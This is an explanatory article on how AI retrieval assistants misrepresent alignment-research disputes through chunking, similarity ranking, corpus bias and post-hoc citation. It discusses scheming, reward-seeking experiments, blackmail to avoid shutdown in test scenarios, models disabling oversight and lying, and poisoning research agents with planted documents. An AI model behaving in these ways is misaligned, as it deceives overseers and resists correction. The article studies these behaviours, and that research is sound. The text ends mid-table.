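# How faithfully AI retrieval assistants report disputes in alignment research

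## How a retrieval assistant produces a cited answer

A retrieval assistant is an AI system that searches for documents and uses them to write an answer with citations. Examples include ChatGPT's search mode, Perplexity, the AI Overviews in Google's results, and smaller chatbots that search a fixed library. People use them to ask about many subjects, including AI alignment, where researchers disagree on many questions.

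AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that act as people intend and in keeping with human values, a definition based on the survey *AI Alignment* (2023). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of general-purpose AI guided by more than 100 experts, adds that the intentions may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The definition is open to argument. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out that intentions, desires and values are significantly different targets, although slogans based on them sound alike.

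### From question to citation

A user might ask a retrieval assistant, "How likely is it that people will lose control of advanced AI?" The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers this question in a chapter that records a dispute over the answer. In this example, the chapter is in the assistant's corpus, the collection of documents it can search. Assistants usually answer using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software places retrieved passages in a language model's input before the model writes.

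Before anyone asks the question, the software cuts each document into passages, often of a fixed length of a few hundred words. A fixed-length cut can fall anywhere in an argument. The loss-of-control chapter reports in one sentence that some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, and in the next that others find them implausible, because they think AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour. A cut between those sentences puts the two sides of the dispute in separate passages.

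An embedding model then turns every passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Developers train this model so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The question goes through the same model, and the software compares its vector *q* with the vector *p* of each passage. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

sim(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖)

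The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. The software keeps the highest-scoring passages, perhaps five or ten.

This score measures how similar a passage is to the query, so a false passage about loss of control can rank as high as a true one. It also rates each passage separately. If an assistant retrieves five passages, all five can make the same argument while the best reply ranks sixth, unless the designers add a step that rewards variety. Assistants that search the open web often leave this stage to an ordinary search engine, which ranks pages by its own rules.

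*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual next step, in which the system composes a prompt from the user's question and the retrieved sources and instructs a language model to write a self-contained answer. The model also contains a great deal of information from its training, and its designers cannot easily ensure that the answer rests on the retrieved sources alone.

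*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways to produce a cited answer. The model can answer from its training, after which the software looks for documents that fit. It can read retrieved documents and write an answer without citations, which a second search then supplies. Or it can be prompted to cite as it writes. Only in the third case can a citation reflect how the model produced the sentence, and even then this isn't guaranteed. In the paper's experiment, the model "post-rationalized" up to 57% of its citations, meaning that it produced the statement from its training and then attached a document that seemed to match. The paper gives the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites a page about Berlin's nightlife because the word appears there.

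### Deep research agents

A deep research agent is a retrieval assistant that searches in many steps and writes a long report. *Deep Research Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the fixed pipeline of ordinary RAG with an agent that plans, searches, reads what it finds and changes its plan. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces the process to three actions: searching the web, fetching a page, or stopping. A search returns titles, addresses and snippets, while a fetch adds a page's content to a growing pool of evidence. The model writes its report from the question and that pool. According to *AgentIR* (2026), these agents often run more than 20 rounds of retrieval, while basic RAG runs one.

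Users see part of this process. According to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, they can edit a proposed research plan and limit the search to sites they choose. They then receive a structured report with citations, whereas the ordinary search mode gives a short summary with links.

More searching gives a minority position more chances to turn up, but it also adds stages at which a position can be lost. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a system in which a lead agent divides the question among subagents, which search in parallel and return condensed findings. If a subagent reads both sides of the loss-of-control dispute and returns only the more alarming one, the lead agent may receive no sign of the disagreement. A separate citation agent then places citations in the finished report, so they are after-the-fact citations in Wallat and colleagues'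 sense, even if they are accurate.

### Four ways to fail

Checking such an answer means splitting it into statements, each a single checkable claim. A source supports a statement if a reader would conclude that the source says it. These two terms help separate four failures that people tend to group together as "hallucination" or "bad citations".

A claim can be false even when its citation is correct, because the cited page may be wrong. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced a single misleading document into the work of several deep research agents, including Gemini Deep Research. No report endorsed the false conclusion without the document, but an average of 54.7% did with it. *DRNOISE* (2026) ran a similar test, adding one ordinary-looking document with a conflicting value and leaving all the truthful records in place. It warns of a "confident, well-cited,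 and wrong conclusion". Both experiments used planted factual errors, so their results apply to alignment research only where a question has a settled answer.

**The cited source does not support the claim.** The claim may still be true, and *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) distinguishes whether a source supports a claim from whether the claim is factually correct. For example, an assistant might correctly write that experts disagree about loss of control but cite a page about AI and employment. A reader who follows the link learns nothing about the disagreement and has to take the claim on trust.

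**An assistant can credit a position to the wrong person or document.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that some experts consider extinction plausible. An assistant could easily turn this into "the report concludes that extinction is plausible" and link to the page that discusses the view. But the report concludes that its contributors differ over how severe the risks may become. Attribution means saying who holds a position, when they stated it and how firmly, and an answer can get any of these wrong while citing a real passage.

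Retrieval assistants sometimes leave out a real dispute, and the clearest measurement of this comes from medicine. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, queried Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity about 13 diagnoses that the medical literature treats as controversial. When the query was just the name of the condition, every answer mentioned the controversy. When the query asked for the condition's symptoms, and so assumed that the condition exists, only 56% of Google's answers and 69% of Perplexity's mentioned it. Some answers left out the controversy even though their own sources discussed it. None of these queries concerned alignment, but it is just as easy to word a question about AI so that it assumes one side's answer.

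A checker can catch a false claim, a bad citation or a wrong name by going through the answer one statement at a time. To catch an omission, the checker must already know what the answer should have contained, because an omission leaves no faulty statement to find.

### Three correct citations and a false consensus

The three sentences below are an invented example of an assistant's answer to the question about losing control. Each sentence links to the loss-of-control chapter of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

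> Losing control of AI could be extremely harmful. It becomes more likely if AI systems are misaligned, meaning their goals conflict with what people intend. In laboratory tests, models have already disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then produced false statements about their actions.

The chapter supports every sentence in the answer, so the answer's citation accuracy (the share of citations whose source supports the statement they are attached to) is 100%. The answer is still misleading, because the user will probably conclude that experts agree the danger is real and already appearing. The user asked how likely loss of control is, and according to the chapter, expert opinion on that question "varies greatly".

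Three omissions remove the dispute from the answer. The first sentence keeps half of a sentence from the chapter and drops the half that calls the likelihood uncertain. The third leaves out that the researchers had told the models to reach a goal "at all costs", and that models showing such behaviour in the laboratory typically fail in basic ways or get caught, as the chapter observes. Any summary makes cuts like these, but together they produce **false consensus**, the presentation of a disputed claim as agreed, even though neither camp would need to call any sentence in the answer false.

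The same chapter could also support the opposite answer. An assistant might write that loss of control would require a system to combine several advanced abilities over long periods, that current systems lack this level of integration, and that current models cannot reliably complete key steps of copying themselves to new hardware. All of this was in the chapter when it was published in February 2026. A user who read only those sentences would conclude that experts see little to worry about, and the citations would again be accurate.

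Real systems can also cite sources fairly carefully and still leave out one side of a debate. In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues tested deep research agents on public controversies, such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels. GPT-5's deep research mode had the highest citation accuracy of the agents tested, 79.1%, and only 12.5% of its relevant statements lacked support from any listed source. Yet 54.7% of its answers to the debate questions gave the case for only one side. Those questions leaned towards one answer and had nothing to do with alignment, and newer models have since replaced GPT-5.

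### False balance and the standard of faithfulness

An assistant that learned to answer everything with "experts disagree" would make the opposite error, **false balance**, which is presenting a claim with little expert support as if experts were evenly split on it. The conclusion of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a test case because it separates what the report's contributors dispute from what they largely accept. They largely agree that current risk management techniques are improving but insufficient, though they differ on whether safeguards will prove adequate in future. If an assistant used the report to describe its contributors' views and gave half its answer to the claim that today's techniques already suffice, it would misrepresent them as divided on a point where they mostly agree.

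*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes two measures that help distinguish false consensus from false balance. Coverage is the share of the viewpoints people actually support that appear in the answer. Validity is the share of the viewpoints in the answer that people actually support. If researchers hold four positions on a question and an assistant presents three, two of which are among the four, its coverage is 2/4 and its validity is 2/3. Low coverage corresponds to false consensus, and low validity to one kind of false balance. Both measures count a view with a few supporters as much as the majority view, so the weighting of minority views needs a separate measure.

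From here on, a **faithful answer** is one that reports the positions informed researchers hold, who holds each one, their reasons, and how widely each position is shared. Wallat and colleagues use the word more narrowly, calling a citation faithful if the source supports the statement and the model relied on that source to write it. Our definition is also stricter than the standard in *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), under which an assistant faced with conflicting opinions should reflect the debate between the retrieved sources and summarise the viewpoints neutrally. An assistant whose search returned sources from only one camp would have no debate to reflect, so it could meet that standard while misreporting the field.

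The broader standard requires someone to decide which researchers count as informed and which positions belong on the list. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* observes that the choice of who proposes and who judges the viewpoints shapes the target. The standard can also require more information than a good source provides. The passage on extinction in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out the dispute fairly and gives the sceptics' reasons, but it divides the experts into "some" and "others", identifies them only through reference numbers, and does not estimate how many hold each view. An assistant that reproduced the passage accurately would still have to find out who the experts are and how many agree with them.

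## What alignment researchers disagree about

Alignment researchers disagree about experimental results, definitions, arguments that no experiment yet settles, forecasts and values, and a single debate often mixes several of these. A faithful answer has to report who holds which position and why, and how hard that is depends on the kind of disagreement. Another experiment may resolve conflicting test results from two laboratories, but people who disagree about what an AI should value could accept the results of every experiment and still disagree.

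### Five kinds of dispute

Some researchers suspect that internet text about AI systems turning against people teaches language models to expect AIs to misbehave, and so to misbehave themselves. Tice and colleagues tested this with synthetic documents and found that training on stories of misaligned AIs made models behave worse, and that stories of aligned AIs might make them behave better. In March 2026 OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described an attempt to repeat this with the same documents on a model similar to its o4-mini. The effect appeared on multiple-choice questions close to the training documents. On more realistic tests, in which the model chatted or carried out tasks, training on the aligned and misaligned documents produced similar scores. This is a mild conflict over **experimental results**, because the teams used different models and OpenAI put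 its model through reasoning training that could have removed the effect.

Other disputes are about **definitions**. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. This definition covers models that want approval for its own sake and models that want it to protect some other goal. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) uses "schemer" for a model that plays along with its training specifically to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Under the broader definition, a schemer is one type of reward-seeker, at least while people are overseeing it. An assistant that treats the two terms as synonyms will report evidence of reward-seeking as evidence of scheming.

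Some arguments are about situations that nobody can yet test, such as the arrival of machines more powerful than humanity. The AI-risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AIs trained by methods like today's will have preferences very different from human ones and, once they are more powerful than people, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. This summary comes from a critical essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which objects that the pair rely on an analogy with evolution and offer no theory that data could refute. An assistant can still report the premises and the objections, but it should take the premises from Yudkowsky and Soares themselves, since opponents rarely state a view as its holders would.

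People who agree about the present can still disagree in their **forecasts**. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub, judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. An assistant that accurately quoted only one of these views could make him look like an optimist or a pessimist. The dispute over loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and disputes over when advanced AI will arrive are also about the future. Today's test results are relevant to these forecasts but don't settle them, because people can accept the same results and disagree about whether the trend will continue.

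The last kind of disagreement concerns **values**. Researchers at OpenAI rewarded models for showing a set of beneficial traits and reported that the training improved alignment broadly. They added that they did not intend the traits to settle which values AI should have, which they think requires "societal deliberation and collective input". Suppose one person thinks an AI should do whatever its user lawfully asks, and another thinks it should sometimes refuse to protect a third party. They would still disagree even if better measurements showed them both how models behave, so an assistant can't answer a question about how models should behave by citing a benchmark score.

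### Will training produce models that seek reward or scheme?

Developers train advanced models partly by reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. But a model whose goal is to do what its developers want can earn the same score as one whose goal is the score itself.

*Scheming AIs* calls the second model a training gamer, provided that it understands how its training works and is aiming at reward. A schemer is a training gamer whose motive is power. The main reason to expect schemers that critics have attacked is the **counting argument**, which runs roughly like this:

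1. Performing well in training may be a good way to gain power later. Developers release models that perform well and change the ones that do not.
2. If so, a very wide range of goals gives a model a reason to perform well. A model that wanted to cover the Earth in statues would behave helpfully for now, and so would a model that wanted to compute digits of pi forever.
3. The goals that lead to good performance without scheming are much more specific.
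4. So a model that performs well is more likely to be a schemer, unless something in the training favours the specific goals.

In the strict form of the argument, every goal compatible with good performance is equally likely. If there are 100 such goals and 99 of them lead to scheming, the probability of a schemer is 99/100. In a looser form, the argument is only that there are many ways to end up with a schemer, which is some reason to expect one.

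In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply by applying the same reasoning to overfitting, where a neural network matches its training examples but fails on new ones. Of all the networks that would match a given set of examples, far more fail on new data than succeed. By this reasoning, trained networks should nearly always overfit badly, but they rarely do. If the reasoning fails for overfitting, Belrose and Pope see no reason to trust it about scheming.

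Belrose and Pope also reject the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when nothing favours one over another. The rule's answer depends on how people divide up the possibilities. Sorting the same 100 goals into "schemes" and "does not scheme", and giving each group an equal chance, lowers the probability of a schemer from 99% to 50%, although nobody has learned anything about training. Belrose and Pope further doubt that models have inner goals separate from their behaviour. They think the behaviour probably comes first, and people describe it in terms of goals afterwards.

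Carlsmith welcomed Belrose and Pope's challenge but objected that their essay addressed only counting arguments and arguments from simplicity, not all the main arguments for scheming. Even if their criticisms fully succeeded, they would remove one reason to expect schemers but would not show that schemers are unlikely, and an assistant should not report that they do.

The overfitting example is strong evidence that counting alone is unreliable. But counting fails there because training favours networks that generalise, and the example doesn't show whether training favours or disfavours schemers. The forum post *Counting arguments in AI safety* allows for such exceptions in its version of the argument, which is that if there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X "absent any strong reason to expect Ys". Both sides therefore need to know what training selects for, which researchers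 have begun to measure.

#### What the o3 experiments found

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, set out to separate two kinds of model that behave identically whenever the grader rewards what developers want. They did it by changing what the models believed. They generated thousands of fake documents, including memos, news articles and style guides, and trained two copies of the same model on them. One copy learned that the grader prefers some behaviour *f* while OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then compared how often each copy showed the behaviour:

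gap = *R*(grader wants *f*, leadership does not) − *R*(leadership wants *f*, grader does not)

Here *R* is the share of attempts in which the model does *f*. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

Setting the two authorities against each other was necessary because, in early trials with only one authority, models tended to infer that users or developers must like whatever the grader liked. A model trying to serve its users would then have looked like a reward-seeker.

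In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and can then complete its coding task only by breaking that promise. The researchers ran the test on two checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise: grader rewards finishing the task | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
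| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents. The figure is easy to misreport as evidence that the researchers made the model dishonest by convincing it that dishonesty pays. Believing that the grader wanted the task finished changed little, while believing that the grader wanted honesty made the model keep its promise. The researchers worry that the model's honesty seems to depend on what it believes about the grader.

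The pattern extended beyond promises. Across 14 coding tests, the team taught models about harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, models increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership or a fictional EU law. When the researchers set two of those other authorities against each other, the gap between them changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on some tests and mixed on others, and the team does not know why.

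They also checked the method against known answers by training three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right authority, but the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The team attributes this to how that version was trained, partly because the original model already favoured the grader. That is plausible, but the method's one clear miss was in the direction of the paper's main finding.

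The o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, so the percentages do not describe the publicly released o3. In a first attempt at replication, a course project titled *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. This counts against the broad claim that RL always makes models into reward-seekers, but one person's project on a different model does not overturn the o3 result.

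#### Why training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* offers a possible explanation for such differences, based on a mathematical toy model. A habit that works in one training task, such as a trick for a certain type of coding problem, gets no reward in the others, but working out what the grader scores highly and then doing it gets rewarded in almost every task. In the toy model, more diverse training therefore makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even if it starts out very rare.

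Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, formalises this sort of reasoning in a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward. The paper's stated hope is that measurements will give researchers common ground for testing the qualitative arguments that currently dominate the subject, and the counting argument is one of these.

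None of this newer work relies on counting possible goals. Højmark and colleagues expect training to select for reward-seeking because it scores well under almost any grader. RL could therefore produce reward-seekers even if Belrose and Pope are right about the counting argument.

It is less clear whether training produces schemers. The o3 experiments cannot distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to power, a limitation noted in the paper. A model could break a promise to please a grader without having any plans beyond the next score. An assistant would be wrong to write that "new experiments confirm Carlsmith's prediction" or that "Belrose and Pope have refuted the case for scheming".

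A position map would prevent both mistakes. This is a list of the positions in a debate, who holds them, their main arguments and the replies, made by people who know the debate. Here it would need to separate at least three questions: whether the counting argument is sound, whether RL increases reward-seeking, and whether RL produces schemers. Belrose and Pope would appear under the first question, and Højmark and colleagues under the second. The two papers appear to conflict only if an assistant merges the questions.

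### Does alignment training carry over to new situations?

Developers cannot train a model on every situation it will meet, so they need good behaviour to generalise from the training examples to other situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) reported that some of Anthropic's training generalised surprisingly well. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Because both come from Anthropic, an assistant that retrieved these two claims could easily report that the company had contradicted itself or changed its mind.

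Claude models were known to sometimes blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, or sabotage a competitor's work, in fictional scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds of training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often the resulting models misbehaved in three such scenarios.

Training on about 10,000 examples of the AI behaving well in similar scenarios reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI explaining its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

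In another training set, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the AI for advice. Unlike in the scenarios above, the AI has no decision of its own to make and no tools to use. This set produced the same improvement as the largest set of scenarios with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model did better on a broader alignment assessment. The improvement depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. When the team left out this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, close to its starting level.

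In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution, combined with fictional stories about admirable AIs, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

The same paper also reports that training directly on scenarios like the test reduced misbehaviour in the test but not in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly in this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The paper therefore contains evidence for a claim like Lindsey's as well as for its own headline claim.

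The two claims are compatible. "Some training carries over" is true if even one method generalises, while "Training often carries over poorly" is about how frequently training fails to generalise. If a developer tried ten methods and three of them generalised, both claims would be true. They would conflict only if the first were that alignment training usually generalises, or the second that it never does.

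The two statements may also be about different things. *Teaching Claude Why* is a case study of techniques that the team chose because they worked, mostly tested on one family of failures. Lindsey was describing a general difficulty that the interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wants to help explain. The statements are seven months and several models apart, so generalisation may have become harder. Neither statement requires that explanation, though, and an assistant that wrote "Anthropic has since reversed its view" would be inventing a change of mind.

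The OpenAI experiment with fictional documents comes closer to a real conflict with Kutasov and colleagues. Both teams trained models on synthetic writing about well-behaved AIs, and both then tested them in quite different situations. Anthropic's models improved a good deal, and OpenAI found little overall benefit. Even here, the details leave room for both results:

- OpenAI used a single existing collection of documents, in which AIs choose the aligned action in safety scenarios. Anthropic's documents explained the constitution, and its stories narrated the characters' reasons and inner lives.
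- After the documents, OpenAI applied RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. Anthropic's follow-up RL targeted harmlessness.
- On the blackmail test, the one closest to Anthropic's, OpenAI's model did benefit from the aligned documents.

The OpenAI post also reports that, on several tests, training on documents about *misaligned* AIs produced better behaviour than training on documents about aligned ones. The researchers have no good explanation, though they suggest that either kind of document may make alignment failures more salient to the model, so that it learns good behaviour faster in later training. They present these as early negative results about one kind of document and say they remain excited about other kinds. "OpenAI finds that alignment training does not generalise" would be a bad summary, particularly as OpenAI also reported broad generalisation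 from rewarding beneficial traits.

A proper test of the disagreement would train one copy of a model on Anthropic's documents and another on OpenAI's, then give both the same later training and the same tests. Until someone runs it, an accurate answer to the user's question is that generalisation depends heavily on the training material and on how much the new situation differs from it. Presenting this as a debate between two camps would be mild false balance.

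### How many researchers hold each view

An essay or experiment shows that somebody holds a position, but it gives very little evidence of how many others do, and an assistant has few good ways to find out.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts "some" experts with "others" in its passage on extinction, but gives no numbers. "Some" could mean 5% of experts or 60%, so an assistant that paraphrases it as "many experts" or "a minority of experts" adds a claim that the source does not support. The report uses firmer language where its contributors largely agree, so an assistant should keep the difference between "some" and "largely".

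Forum scores and author lists are worse signs of support. On the forum LessWrong, evhub's post on the difficulty of alignment has a score of 416, and vigji's failed replication had a score of 3 soon after it appeared. These scores depend on who reads the forum, how well known the writer is and how long the post has been up. Apollo Research attached a note to its framework saying that the broader judgements about reducing AI risk are those of Apollo's authors, and not necessarily those of their co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research or of their co-authors' institutions. An assistant that counted the framework as agreement among four organisations would be ignoring that note.

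Surveys of experts are the better tool, but a percentage from a survey means little without the sample, response rate and exact question. Alignment specialists are a different population from AI researchers in general, and people who already worry about AI may be more likely to specialise in alignment. If few of those invited reply, people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

The wording of a survey question matters at least as much. Suppose a survey asked whether RL will produce reward-seekers, as Højmark and colleagues define them. A researcher who expects models to chase test scores, and nothing worse, could answer yes. If the survey asked about schemers in Carlsmith's sense, the same researcher could answer no. A news story could report either result as the share of experts who "expect deceptive AI", and an assistant that retrieved only the news story could not tell which question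 the experts had answered.

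## Which documents and viewpoints the assistant finds

A retrieval assistant can only cite a position that appears in its corpus. If Belrose and Pope's reply to the counting argument isn't there, no search will find it, and the model can at best recall it from training. If the reply is there, it still has to rank among the few passages that the software gives to the model. Users can't tell whether a document is missing or badly ranked, but a missing document has to be added to the corpus, while bad ranking requires a better search.

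### Assistants built for alignment questions

In 2023 three students at McGill University built AlignmentSearch, a chatbot that answered questions about AI alignment with citations. They were responding to a $5,000 bounty for a chatbot that could talk newcomers through common misunderstandings. It drew on the Alignment Research Dataset, a collection of papers, forum posts and other writing about alignment. The students split the documents into passages of about 220 tokens (roughly 160 words) and used ChatGPT to write the answers.

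Some of the students' choices affected whose views could appear in that answer. They attached the author and title to every passage, so a search for the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's view of interpretability could find a passage he wrote even if it didn't name him. They removed LessWrong posts with negative karma, a score based on readers' votes. They also planned to favour a curated set of frequently asked questions and answers from Stampy, a volunteer project that explains AI safety.

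These are sensible choices for a beginner's guide. But votes measure what a forum's readers think of a post, and readers can vote down good arguments for unpopular views as well as bad arguments.

One early user asked AlignmentSearch why people think AI is an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. The answer described a catastrophic scenario and added that some people discount the risk as too vague or unlikely. It cited the same source for both points, so the user learned that sceptics exist but got only one document in which to look for either side's reasons.

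The Stampy volunteers then built their own chatbot on AlignmentSearch and put it on their website, AISafety.info. They pruned the dataset to favor quality over quantity and set up a process to fetch new articles. According to AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, the chatbot gives a human-written answer from the site when one matches the question, and generates an answer only when none does. Whether the answer to a common question mentions a dispute therefore depends on the volunteer who wrote it, and retrieval matters mainly for less common questions.

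### What the Alignment Research Dataset contains

The stored version of the *AI Alignment Research Dataset* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) has 14,271 documents. They include papers from arXiv, a server where researchers post their work, and selected posts from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. The dataset also includes posts from the Alignment Forum (a site for more technical discussion), video transcripts, and the complete blogs of organisations and individuals such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

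The collection is held in StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset* repository. File sizes there give only a rough idea of how much of the text comes from each source, because the files also contain titles, dates and other details.

| Source | Size (MB) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 117 | 27% |
| Alignment Forum | 80 | 18% |
| Individually chosen documents | 70 | 16% |
| LessWrong | 56 | 13% |
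| Blogs | 56 | 13% |
| Effective Altruism Forum | 29 | 7% |
| YouTube | 21 | 5% |
| Everything else | 11 | 2% |

The three forums together supply about 38% of the text. The AISafety.info questions and answers supply about 0.2%, so a plain similarity search would rarely return them unless the designers gave them extra weight.

The maintainers warn people who want to train language models on the collection that its LessWrong posts overweight "doom and existential risk". The warning matters for retrieval too. If most passages about a question predict catastrophe, a search that picks the best-matching passages will probably return mostly those predictions. Dropping LessWrong wouldn't necessarily fix this, because many of the same people write on the other two forums and on the blogs.

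Dropping the forums altogether would create a different gap. Kirchner and colleagues used the first version of the dataset to study where alignment research appears. They turned each article's title and abstract into a vector and used a clustering algorithm to sort the articles into five groups. Articles in one group, labelled alignment foundations, tried to clarify the field's basic concepts. Most of these articles were on the Alignment Forum. The group had comparatively few writers and little connection to the more applied groups. An assistant that searched only arXiv in 2022 would have missed most of this work.

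The same study shows how easily a corpus can misrepresent a field. In the first collection, the number of alignment papers on arXiv appeared to fall after 2020. The researchers found that this was because many of the reading lists they had gathered papers from dated from 2020 or earlier. They then trained a classifier to find more alignment papers on arXiv, and the larger collection showed rapid growth. An assistant with only the first collection could have cited real documents as evidence of a decline that had not happened.

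### Newer tools

One of the dataset's developers acknowledged in 2026 that its public copy was out of date. The software that gathers the data collects forum posts but not their comments. This is a serious gap for anyone interested in disputes, because the first reply to an argument on a forum is usually a comment.

*I built a semantic search engine for LessWrong* describes a tool that searches roughly 372,000 documents, about 290,000 of which are LessWrong comments. It takes the address of a post and returns the 100 most similar documents. The developer kept only LessWrong items with karma of at least 5. vigji's failed replication of the reward-seeking result had a score of 3 soon after it appeared, so it would have been excluded at that point.

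Scry works differently because the user's own AI agent writes the database queries, which can combine similarity with other conditions. One suggested request is for the four posts with more than 200 karma that differ most from one another. Scry's developer announced it in *Show LW* as a search tool over LessWrong, arXiv, the technology forum Hacker News and other sources, and by September 2026 reported that it covered 500 terabytes of text from across the internet. An agent could use Scry to look specifically for replies to an essay, or to check how many different people wrote the passages it has found, but only if the user or the agent thinks to do so.

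Another project from 2026 used Claude to build a database of AI safety papers. The developer started with about 350 papers, collected roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Claude read the 3,000 or so that it confidently classified as AI safety. The database has since grown to nearly 4,000 papers. The developer acknowledges that this method favours work connected to the starting papers and under-represents blog posts and anything else outside the citation network. Such a database could easily include Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs*, which is on arXiv, and leave out Belrose and Pope's reply, which is an online essay. This gap is roughly the reverse of the one in the Alignment Research Dataset.

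### Searching the open web

General assistants such as ChatGPT's search mode can find critics who have never posted on an alignment forum. They can also find newspaper articles, company announcements and pages written to attract search traffic. These appear in the same results as specialist arguments, so a news story about a dispute may rank above the papers in which the dispute took place.

Search results also change over time. *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* (Chen and Choi, 2024) cites earlier research in which only 30% of the web addresses overlapped when researchers repeated a query two months later. Two people who ask the same question in October and December may therefore read about different sides of a debate, even if no researcher has changed position. With a fixed corpus, someone can at least check what is missing.

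### Why counting documents does not count researchers

Suppose 100 researchers disagree about whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. Twenty expect one and write ten posts each, while the other 80 do not and write one post each. The 20 then account for 200 of the 280 posts in the corpus, or 71%. An assistant could cite many real posts to support the claim that "most researchers expect a catastrophe", even though 80% of them do not.

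In practice, researchers' output is also very uneven. Kirchner and colleagues found six researchers with more than 60 articles each, while most had written only a few. Document length adds to the imbalance because assistants retrieve passages, and longer documents contain more of them. At 220 tokens per passage, a 22,000-token essay supplies 100 passages, while a 2,200-token rebuttal supplies ten.

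Some positions also produce less writing than others. A researcher who finds a danger far-fetched has little reason to write a paper about it. Kirchner and colleagues point out that important topics may have no public documents because researchers thought publishing on them was dangerous, and that counting articles favours questions that are easy to write about. Reweighting the documents cannot recover the views of people who wrote nothing.

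### Why similarity search ignores stance

The sentences "Reinforcement learning will produce schemers" and "Reinforcement learning will not produce schemers" contradict each other, but they share a topic and almost every word, so an embedding model will usually give them similar vectors. A question about whether reinforcement learning produces schemers will be close to both. The similarity score is therefore good for finding passages about schemers but a poor way to tell which side each passage takes.

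An obvious remedy is to penalise passages that repeat each other. The standard method is maximal marginal relevance (MMR). It picks the passage most similar to the question, then repeatedly adds the one with the highest value of

score(*d*) = λ · sim(*d*, *q*) − (1 − λ) · max sim(*d*, *s*)

Here *d* is a candidate passage, *q* is the question, and *s* stands for each passage already selected. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much relevance counts compared with novelty.

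The table below uses invented similarities and λ = 0.5 to choose two passages about schemers.

| Passage | Similarity to question | Similarity to A | MMR score after choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the counting argument for schemers | 0.90 | – | – |
| B: a reply to the counting argument | 0.88 | 0.95 | −0.035 |
| C: a different argument for schemers | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

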